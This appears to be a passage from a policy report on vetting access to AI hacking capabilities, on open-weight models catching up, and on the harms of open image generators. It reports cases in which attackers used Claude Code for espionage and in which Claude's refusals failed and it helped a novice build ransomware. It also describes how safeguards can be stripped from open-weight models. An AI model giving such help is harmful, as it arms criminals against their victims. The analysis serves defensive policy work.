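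The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Defenders can download the same models, so the limits need not leave them worse equipped than attackers, but they do remove the advantage Astra would have given them.

A small organisation with no security staff, such as a waterworks, will probably not apply to either programme, but its contractor might. Anthropic can approve a security firm to use Claude for a client if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from using their access for customers and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, charities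 and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access. The Vanguard USA also reports a $1 billion initiative to support the professionals who protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how tightly it limits its public model. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Tight limits make the model reserved for vetted users more valuable, although OpenAI says a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

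### Four kinds of attacker

How much protection vetting gives depends on what an attacker can do without the restricted model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four types of user in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

- Ordinary users don't alter a model and rely on tools that others have published.
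- Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build automated agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

These types correspond only roughly to novices, skilled individuals, organised criminals and states, because the framework ranks people by what they can do to a model. A gifted hacker may never have retrained a model, and a criminal gang could belong to any of the first three types.

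| Attacker | What they lack | What a restricted model would supply | What they can use instead | Hardening that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | knowledge of almost every step | a working attack, and help when it fails | ready-made kits, weaker public models, altered models that others share | automatic updates, multi-factor login, email filters |
| Skilled individuals | time, and knowledge outside their speciality | work on many targets at once, help with unfamiliar systems | free testing tools, open-weight models they alter themselves | taking equipment off the internet, separating networks |
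| Organised criminals | a steady supply of unknown flaws | cheap new exploits | exploits and stolen passwords for sale, hired specialists | fast patching, offline backups, checks on payments |
| States | enough staff to pursue every target | speed and scale | their own experts and models, stolen weights | watching for intruders, manual operation, practised recovery |

A capable group can also make less skilled attackers more capable. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which novices can then download and run without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

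The cost of running a model limits how widely an altered copy spreads. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But one group can pay for the machines and sell access to others. In 2023, a seller on criminal forums advertised a chatbot called WormGPT, reportedly built on an open-weight model from 2021.

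Something similar happened with Mirai, a program that took control of home cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators published the code in autumn 2016. Within weeks, other people used a version of it in an attack that made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. One of those who later pleaded guilty in connection with the attack was a minor when it happened.

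### What stopped the documented attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools. Outside researchers complained that the report gave them few technical details to check.

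The case fits the table's last row, since the group already had hackers and gained mainly speed. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. It is therefore unclear how many targets escaped because of their own defences, how many because of Claude's errors and how many because Anthropic closed the accounts.

In May 2026 Google described a criminal group that had prepared a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that the group had used AI to prepare it. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step in a widely used administration tool. Google said that the criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale and that Google's discovery of it may have stopped them. Google did not think the group had used its Gemini models, so tighter limits on Gemini would have made no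 difference.

A third case involved much less skill. Amazon reported that between January and February 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords and no second authentication step, without exploiting any software flaw. When a network was better defended, the attacker usually gave up and looked for an easier one.

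| Case | What restriction did | What monitoring did | What depended on the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | failed to keep the group out, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China | Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed accounts and warned victims after some break-ins | noticing the intruders before Anthropic did |
| Google zero-day | no known effect | Google's analysts found the exploit and told the software's maker | installing the fix, keeping passwords secret |
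| Amazon firewalls | no known effect | Amazon found the campaign after break-ins had begun | hiding login pages, requiring a second login step |

Monitoring did more than restriction in all three cases. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the group's requests ran on Anthropic's servers, but this kind of monitoring stops working when attackers run a model themselves. Google found the exploit by watching criminals, which can continue whatever model they use.

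Such reports probably make restriction look less useful than it is, because they leave out novices who give up after a refusal. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its models had refused clearly malicious requests, and that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and its models have improved greatly since, but the claim is plausible for beginners.

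An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, shows how much a beginner could gain when Claude's refusals failed. It describes a seller in Britain who apparently could not have written working ransomware without Claude, and who offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic closed the account, but it could not recall the copies already sold. The report also describes an extortionist who used Claude against at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

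States need the newest models less. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that it linked, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The software got its commands from an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so vetting programmes at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have affected the attackers. They reached the model through an online service, which could have cut them off, but they could also have run their own copy.

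### The many and the few

Novices need the most help and have the fewest alternatives, so restricting access should change their behaviour most. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) adds that people who spend years learning to build bridges or study viruses also absorb their profession's rules about harm, while an AI adviser can give an outsider the same ability without that training. If so, newcomers may be more dangerous than their limited skill suggests, and an estimate based on how many experts have turned to crime would understate the risk.

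In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution essay, Chan expects small groups to gain abilities that only states used to have. He warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out the system with the weakest rules, and therefore wants the United States and China to agree on common limits for AI models. Without such limits, a strict vetting programme at one company may only send a determined user to another, and beginners who don't know where to go can learn from those who do.

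However, the attackers vetting is least likely to stop have caused some of the worst damage. Western governments blamed Russia's military for the 2017 NotPetya worm, which needed no AI. The Mirai botnet is a partial counterexample, because a teenager could cause wide disruption once someone else had done the hard part. But it also shows that keeping novices away from the original tool is not enough if a capable group publishes a copy.

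The two claims are compatible because they are about different quantities. Suppose 10,000 low-skill attackers cause $20,000 of damage each ($200 million in all) and ten capable groups cause $100 million each ($1 billion in all). If restriction halves the first total and cuts the second by 5 percent, it prevents $150 million of damage. Two-thirds of that reduction comes from the low-skill attackers, but the capable groups cause about 90 percent of the damage that remains.

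Basic hardening also works best against low-skill attackers. Amazon's intruder gave up against defences that any competent company can install. Keeping novices away from Astra therefore adds little protection for a bank with those defences. It helps a waterworks with a default password more, provided that the attack would have needed Astra. The attacks on the 600 firewalls needed only public AI services, so restricting access to the most advanced skills would not have stopped them.

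Restriction may do the most good against organised criminals, who have money but usually no research team. On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, for selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. A criminal group could easily pay that, so its lack of access to a comparable model protects Linux users until they install the fixes. In a related test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra with Blue refused them all. The safeguards therefore seem to withhold something such a group would want and could not easily replace.

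This is a reason to vet people strictly before giving them tools that build new exploits, and less strictly for everyday defensive work. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow that pattern. OpenAI's do too for older models, but under its rules for Astra, many Blue members get the same refusals as users of the public version.

In the invented example, a hardening measure that cut the capable groups' damage by 15 percent would save $150 million, the same as restriction. If an altered open-weight model then gave the low-skill attackers everything that restriction had denied them, restriction would save $100 million less. Hardening would still save $150 million unless the model also helped attackers defeat the defence.

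## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

A developer can withhold a capability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, open-weight developers took more than a year to match it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on unusual machine-learning tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but R1 did not fully catch up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Most measurements of the lag since late 2025 fall between three and seven months.

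### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on some test and counting the months between the two releases. In June, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index of difficult tests in science, programming and other subjects. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

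Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that leading open-weight models had been four months behind the most capable models on average since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

The difference is too small to show a trend, because the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put it at least eight months behind, while a score at the top would match GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller than this suggests, since benchmark errors tend to affect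 similar models in the same way.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has the most detailed measurements for hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest, and the hardest needed ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

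AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking. In long attacks, V4-Pro therefore trails the best closed models by more than AISI's overall figure of four to seven months.

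GLM-5.2's lag depends on the test. The third row of the table comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Test | Closed models that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

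If the pattern holds, a criminal who needs help with one step of an attack will get it from an open-weight model sooner than a criminal who wants the model to run the whole attack. AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so these figures don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology.

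AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag had shortened by mid-2026, but AISI said this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August, roughly four to five months after Anthropic announced and withheld Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, that attackers now have access to similarly capable models. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3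 was about four months behind.

Other results suggest a longer lag. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an Epoch index of hacking benchmarks. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and two models with similar success rates in one set of tests may still differ on harder targets. The restriction on Mythos-level hacking therefore lasted from four months to somewhat more than six, depending on how closely a rival has to match Mythos Preview.

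### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power, and newer chips do more work per dollar. Developers can also save money through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training a cheaper model to imitate its answers. They get some of the results of the original research without paying for it.

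Estimates of the gain from algorithms differ widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Aaron Scher suggested a 60-fold annual fall in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis that he said might contain major mistakes. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, while Scher looked for the least computing power with which any model had reached a given benchmark score, so his figure also includes better training data and distillation.

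For a model that costs $100 million to train today, the difference is enormous:

| Yearly fall in cost | After six months | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $58 million | $33 million | $11 million | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | $32 million | $10 million | $1 million | 3 years |
| 60-fold | $13 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.7 years |

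The same arithmetic shows how long a developer with less computing power needs to catch up:

**years to catch up = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)**

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to catch up if efficiency improved threefold a year, and just under seven months if it improved 60-fold. Recent models' lags fit the higher estimate better. In Epoch's data, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about eleven times as much computing power as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. In that time, a threefold yearly gain would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.7, and even a 60-fold gain would reduce it by a factor of only seven. But Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative, and OpenAI may have used more than it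 needed.

Distillation may also limit what followers learn. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This would make sense if the models Kimi K3 learned from usually refused to write exploits, leaving it few examples to imitate. In that case, restricting a model's attack skills to vetted users also slows developers who try to copy those skills.

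Models also get cheaper to use. For hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

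Falling training costs also help the leading developers, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains. If training becomes three times as efficient, a company with $10 million can build a model that used to cost $30 million. The paper calls this wider access to a given capability the access effect. Meanwhile, a company with $1 billion can build a model that would have cost $3 billion, which the paper calls the performance effect. Companies with the most computing power therefore usually discover new capabilities first, even while their earlier discoveries spread.

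This gives the leading developers an early view of the dangers. Pilz and colleagues want them to test for new risks and share what they find, and want governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available. The protection the lead itself provides depends on the task. Once a model can write a fake email that deceives most people, a better model gives its user little more. But when used to search for software flaws, a better model may keep finding ones the older model missed.

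### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models scarce indefinitely.

Her reason is that policies aimed at the frontier differ from policies aimed at a fixed capability. She illustrated the difference by imagining uranium that gets easier to turn into a bomb each year. To stop a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage, governments have to control every AI system able to help, and the number of such systems grows as costs fall.

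Toner wants society to use the adaptation buffer to build defences. She says it begins once people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. She thought that AI companies' tests already made such a forecast possible for AI help with known pathogens, and that work on defences should begin.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, and building the newest models' security skills into widely used software before attackers have similar models. She also suggests that governments plan how to recover from a major attack on the whole economy. For biology, she lists DNA screening, better disease detection, protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

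Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a time, a form of limited nonproliferation she supports. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. Suppose models can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 10 hours, a dangerous attack would take an expert 40 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every five months. Models would be able to carry out the attack in ten months. If open-weight models follow six months later, defenders who act on the forecast have 16 months to prepare, while those who wait until a model demonstrates the capability have six.

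Forecasts can be wrong by several months. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. A jump of that size would cut the 16 months in the example to nine.

Toner also says her strategy could fail if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval, international conflict or AI systems that escape human control. It could also fail if the buffer is too short, if the defences are too hard to build, or if new techniques suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

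Attackers can make a model they downloaded months ago more capable without training a new one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to do this, such as giving the model more computing power for each question or connecting it to better tools. One technique let a small open-weight model match a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. In a Lyptus Research study of hacking, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks about three times as long when it had five times as much text to work with. Once a successful method is public, anyone can copy it.

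Her argument covers misuse by people, not loss of control over AI systems, where she is less confident that adaptation would work. She thinks some supporters of nonproliferation only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view, but she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to restrict access indefinitely.

### Which defences can be ready in time

The table compares the lag for hacking with the time that some defences take.

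| Process | Approximate time | Finished in 4 months? | Finished in 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up in hacking (the buffer) | 4 to 7 months | | |
| Release a patch for one serious flaw | 2 weeks | yes | yes |
| Install the patch across companies, counting from the private report | 3 to 5 months | in some companies | yes |
| Develop a vaccine on the 100-day target | 3.3 months | yes, but nobody has done it | yes, but nobody has done it |
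| Develop a vaccine at the record Covid-19 pace | 11 months | no | no |
| Bring the new US policy on DNA screening fully into effect | 11 months | no | no |
| Replace industrial equipment | 20 years or more | no | no |

The patch row covers a single flaw, but a model like Mythos Preview finds thousands. Open-source maintainers completed about three fixes a day between May and November, by Anthropic's count, and at that pace they would complete fewer than 400 in four months. Companies that control their own code could fix far more in the same time.

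The vaccine rows also make the buffer look more useful than it is. Vaccine development starts when scientists have the pathogen's genome, and defenders can't know the genome of a pathogen that nobody has built. During the buffer they can only work on prototype vaccines and factories, and that work takes longer than a few months. The buffer in biology might be longer or shorter than the one AISI measured for hacking.

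Owners of old industrial equipment can disconnect it from the internet while a capability is restricted, if they have the staff. But a few months is usually too little time to pass a law, hire inspectors and then start the work.

Publishing a fix can briefly make the danger worse. Firefox is open-source, so fixes can become public before users receive them in an update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and that the attacks required only one click from the user. An open-weight model therefore does not need to be as good as the best closed model at finding flaws if attackers can give it the fixes that the closed model produces. Software makers can reduce this risk by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing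 them.

### What a few months are worth

A short delay prevents some harm even if defenders do nothing with it, although Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a few months of restriction leave society with the same work to do. Suppose wide access to a new capability would add $12 billion a year to the damage from attacks. Six months of restriction would then prevent $6 billion of damage. If defenders used that time to reduce the later damage by 10 percent, they would save another $1.2 billion every year. These savings have to be weighed against what legitimate users lose during the six months, which is much harder to estimate.

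Restricting each new model for a while would also keep attackers permanently behind defenders who have vetted access. Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months in hacking, and that the length of the tasks closed models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months. On those figures, defenders with the best closed model could automate tasks about twice as long as attackers with the best open one.

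The Firefox result supports Toner's doubt that such a lead is enough, because a flaw that a newer model finds first still endangers users until they install the fix. The lead is most useful to software companies and banks with their own security teams, and does little for a waterworks that has no one to run the newer model.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how far open-weight models have caught up. Puri notes that many people suspect developers of tuning models to score well on tests without making them equally useful. GLM-5.2's lag is longer on The Last Ones than on short tasks, and Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. Both findings would fit this suspicion. If it is correct, restriction protects society for longer than the general indexes imply.

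But tests can also underestimate what attackers could do. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, whereas a determined criminal would. However, its simulated networks had no defenders, so they were easier for both open and closed models to attack than a well-guarded bank would be. The lag measures how long an open-weight model takes to match the capability of an earlier closed one. It does not show whether either is capable enough to do serious damage.

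Chip controls could lengthen the lag by slowing the companies that train open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Under the formula for catching up, halving a follower's computing power would add roughly seven and a half months to the lag if efficiency improves threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, but only about two months if it improves 60-fold, as Scher estimates. The historical record doesn't show how much controls have lengthened the lag, because nobody knows how long it would have been if Chinese developers could have bought every chip they wanted.

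Once someone has published a model, chip controls do little to stop people from using it. Puri calculated the computing power needed to run several kinds of fraud and disinformation campaign with small models. Ten older Nvidia chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for any of them, though a campaign could still fail for other reasons. Common business and scientific uses of AI need more computing power than these campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the criminals would stop legitimate users too.

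Relying on restriction alone also risks sudden failure. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single technical advance that made training much cheaper could cause instability.

A more troubling possibility is that defenders will waste the buffer by preparing only after an attack. Many English GP practices left a patch uninstalled for the two months before WannaCry, then installed it within days of the attack. If most organisations behave like this, a longer restriction postpones the damage without reducing it, and with a contagious pathogen the first attack could be catastrophic. But Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws while Mythos Preview was restricted, and the US government tightened DNA screening without waiting for an attack with synthetic DNA. Organisations with staff and a clear duty to act can use a few months well. Hospitals and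 small utilities often have neither, so money and deadlines would probably help them more than an extra month of restriction.

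## Open image generators: what happened after access could no longer be restricted

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a system that turned written descriptions into realistic pictures. It ran only on OpenAI's computers, and people had to join a waiting list to use it. OpenAI filtered out requests for sexual, violent and political images, and until September it did not let users edit photographs of real faces. Google described a similar system, Imagen, in May but decided not to release it.

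On 22 August 2022, the British company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on a gaming computer. The software included a filter that blacked out sexual images and a step that added an invisible watermark to each picture. Both worked on the finished picture, outside the model, so users could switch them off by changing the program. When OpenAI ended its waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, anyone with a suitable computer had already been able to make unfiltered images for five weeks.

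Stability AI tried to build a restriction into the next version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, by removing most nudity from its training data. After the model came out that November, many users complained that it drew people badly, and they kept using the old one. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser data filter. In 2024 Runway, which had helped build the early versions, took down its official copy of one of them, but other copies stayed online.

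### What people made

Sexual deepfakes, which put a real person into a fake sexual image, existed before Stable Diffusion. In 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that "undressed" women in photographs, withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Open image models made sexual deepfakes more realistic and easier to make. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 "nudify" services in September 2023 and attributed the growth of these services to open image models.

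People also share small add-on files that adapt an open model to draw a particular person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 of these files available for download, 96 percent of them depicting women. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-protection group, about 6 percent of people aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a fake nude image of them.

The best series of figures on child abuse imagery comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material and has it removed. Its analysts saw the first AI-made examples in spring 2023, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The counts below cover realistic material that is illegal in Britain. They come from two IWF publications, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and from The Free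 Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the IWF's statement that the combined total rose by 14 percent in 2025.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the half-year figures |

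The number of still images in the table fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply. Such counts depend partly on what the public reports and where analysts look. In 2023, for example, the IWF found more than 20,000 AI-made images, not all of them illegal, on one dark-web forum in one month. The counts also leave out fakes that pass as photographs. The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim.

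The rise in AI-generated videos is too large to dismiss as a change in reporting. Several open-weight video generators appeared between late 2024 and early 2025, which fits the timing of the rise, although the published counts don't show which tools people used. The AI-generated videos are also more extreme than other abuse videos. The IWF put 65 percent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the others.

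AI-made pictures were still only 1 percent of the child sexual abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on in 2025. But real children are often among the victims. Offenders train models on photographs of past abuse and use the models to make new images of the same children.

The role of open models in fraud and politics is less certain. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The voice came from a commercial online service, not an open model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but says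 that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

### Detectors and labels

Detection software looks for statistical traces that a generator leaves in an image, video or recording. It does well on the collections of fakes that researchers use for testing but much worse on fakes that circulate online. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected material that had spread online in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on it. The detectors scored 45 percent lower on images, 48 percent lower on audio and 50 percent lower on video than in earlier tests. The best commercial image detector was right about 82 percent of the time.

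Such a detector would be hard to use on a social network, where most pictures are genuine. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are fake and the detector correctly classifies 82 percent of both fake and real images. It would catch 82 fakes and wrongly flag 1,782 real photographs, so fewer than 5 percent of its warnings would be correct. A review of 56 studies found that people without help told fakes from genuine material about 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

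Provenance labels record where a picture came from. A camera or image generator can attach a signed record to the file or hide a watermark in the pixels. Social networks often remove the signed record or fail to display it. In 2025 the publication Indicator published more than 500 AI-made posts on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them.

People who use open-weight models can avoid labeling the output. Tse and colleagues explain that a company offering a model online can watermark everything it produces, but someone running the model on their own computer can skip that step. Developers can build the watermark into the weights instead, but users can remove it by retraining the model or editing the weights.

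Since 2 December 2026, European law has required even generators that were on the market before August to label their output in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The fine is up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The labels should help identify pictures from ordinary commercial services. But a forger with an old copy of Stable Diffusion can ignore the rule, and people who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more.

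Labels on genuine photographs are more promising, because they don't depend on the forger's cooperation. If a newspaper's cameras digitally sign every picture, readers can check that a photograph came from the newspaper, whatever model others use to make fakes. But a signature proves only where the file came from, and most photographs won't have one for years.

### When knowing that an image is fake helps

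Deception depends on people believing something false, so a correction can undo much of the harm. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed down American share prices. Officials denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

A company can stop fraud even if nobody detects the fake. It can require staff to confirm large payments by calling a number already on file, and to get a second person's approval. These checks work equally well against a cloned voice, a skilled impressionist and a stolen email account.

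Political fakes have so far done less harm than many people feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. In the other half, people could usually have made similar content cheaply without AI. This supports the view that voters and journalists can adapt, though it offers little evidence about how they would handle a convincing fake released the night before a close election.

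Corrections don't always work either. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, some people who had been specifically warned that a video was a deepfake still relied on it when judging whether the person in it was guilty. Public awareness of deepfakes also helps liars dismiss real evidence. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of abuse were generated by AI.

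A fake sexual image can harm its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. In January 2024, users of X shared AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post had about 45 million views before X removed it some 17 hours later. Few viewers can have thought the images were real. When classmates share a fake nude image of a schoolgirl, she suffers because people she knows have seen it and because someone chose to degrade her. Labeling the image as AI-made changes neither of these things.

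Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the ban, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* that nudification apps affect real people, overwhelmingly women, "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them".

Detection still has some uses here. Police need to know whether an abuse image shows a child who is in danger now, and a realistic fake can waste their time. An extortionist's threat to send a fake nude to someone's family is weaker if the family will believe the victim that it is fake. But these benefits are small compared with those of detecting faked news photographs.

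These images are mostly a bounded harm, since an abuser has to choose each victim, but mitigation still works poorly against them. A spam filter can make a phishing attempt fail, but nobody can install a filter that prevents a stranger from altering a photograph at home, and the image does much of its damage as soon as a few people see it. A harm can therefore be bounded, with a limit on how large one attack can become, even when defenders have no way to stop it.

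Britain's National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation advise parents to keep pictures of their children off public social media, The Free Press Journal reports. This makes abuse by strangers harder by leaving them fewer photographs to use, but it does little about classmates, who can take their own. It also means that potential victims and their families give up part of ordinary life because of what others might do.

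### Removal and punishment

Removing an image soon after it is posted limits how many people see it, but platforms have not always done this voluntarily. In one experiment, researchers led by Li Qiwei posted 50 AI-made nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under the site's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others more than three weeks later. X risked legal liability only if it ignored the copyright complaints.

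The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, creates a similar duty for intimate images. It makes publishing an intimate image of someone without consent a crime, even if the image is a realistic fake, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't comply.

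The duty is too new to know how much it has reduced circulation. Its 48-hour limit is much longer than the 17 hours in which the Swift post reached 45 million views, although most victims' images spread far more slowly. Civil liberties groups object that platforms will remove lawful material to avoid penalties, because the Act has few safeguards against false complaints. The Act also does not regulate image generators, so it does not stop an abuser from making a new picture after each removal.

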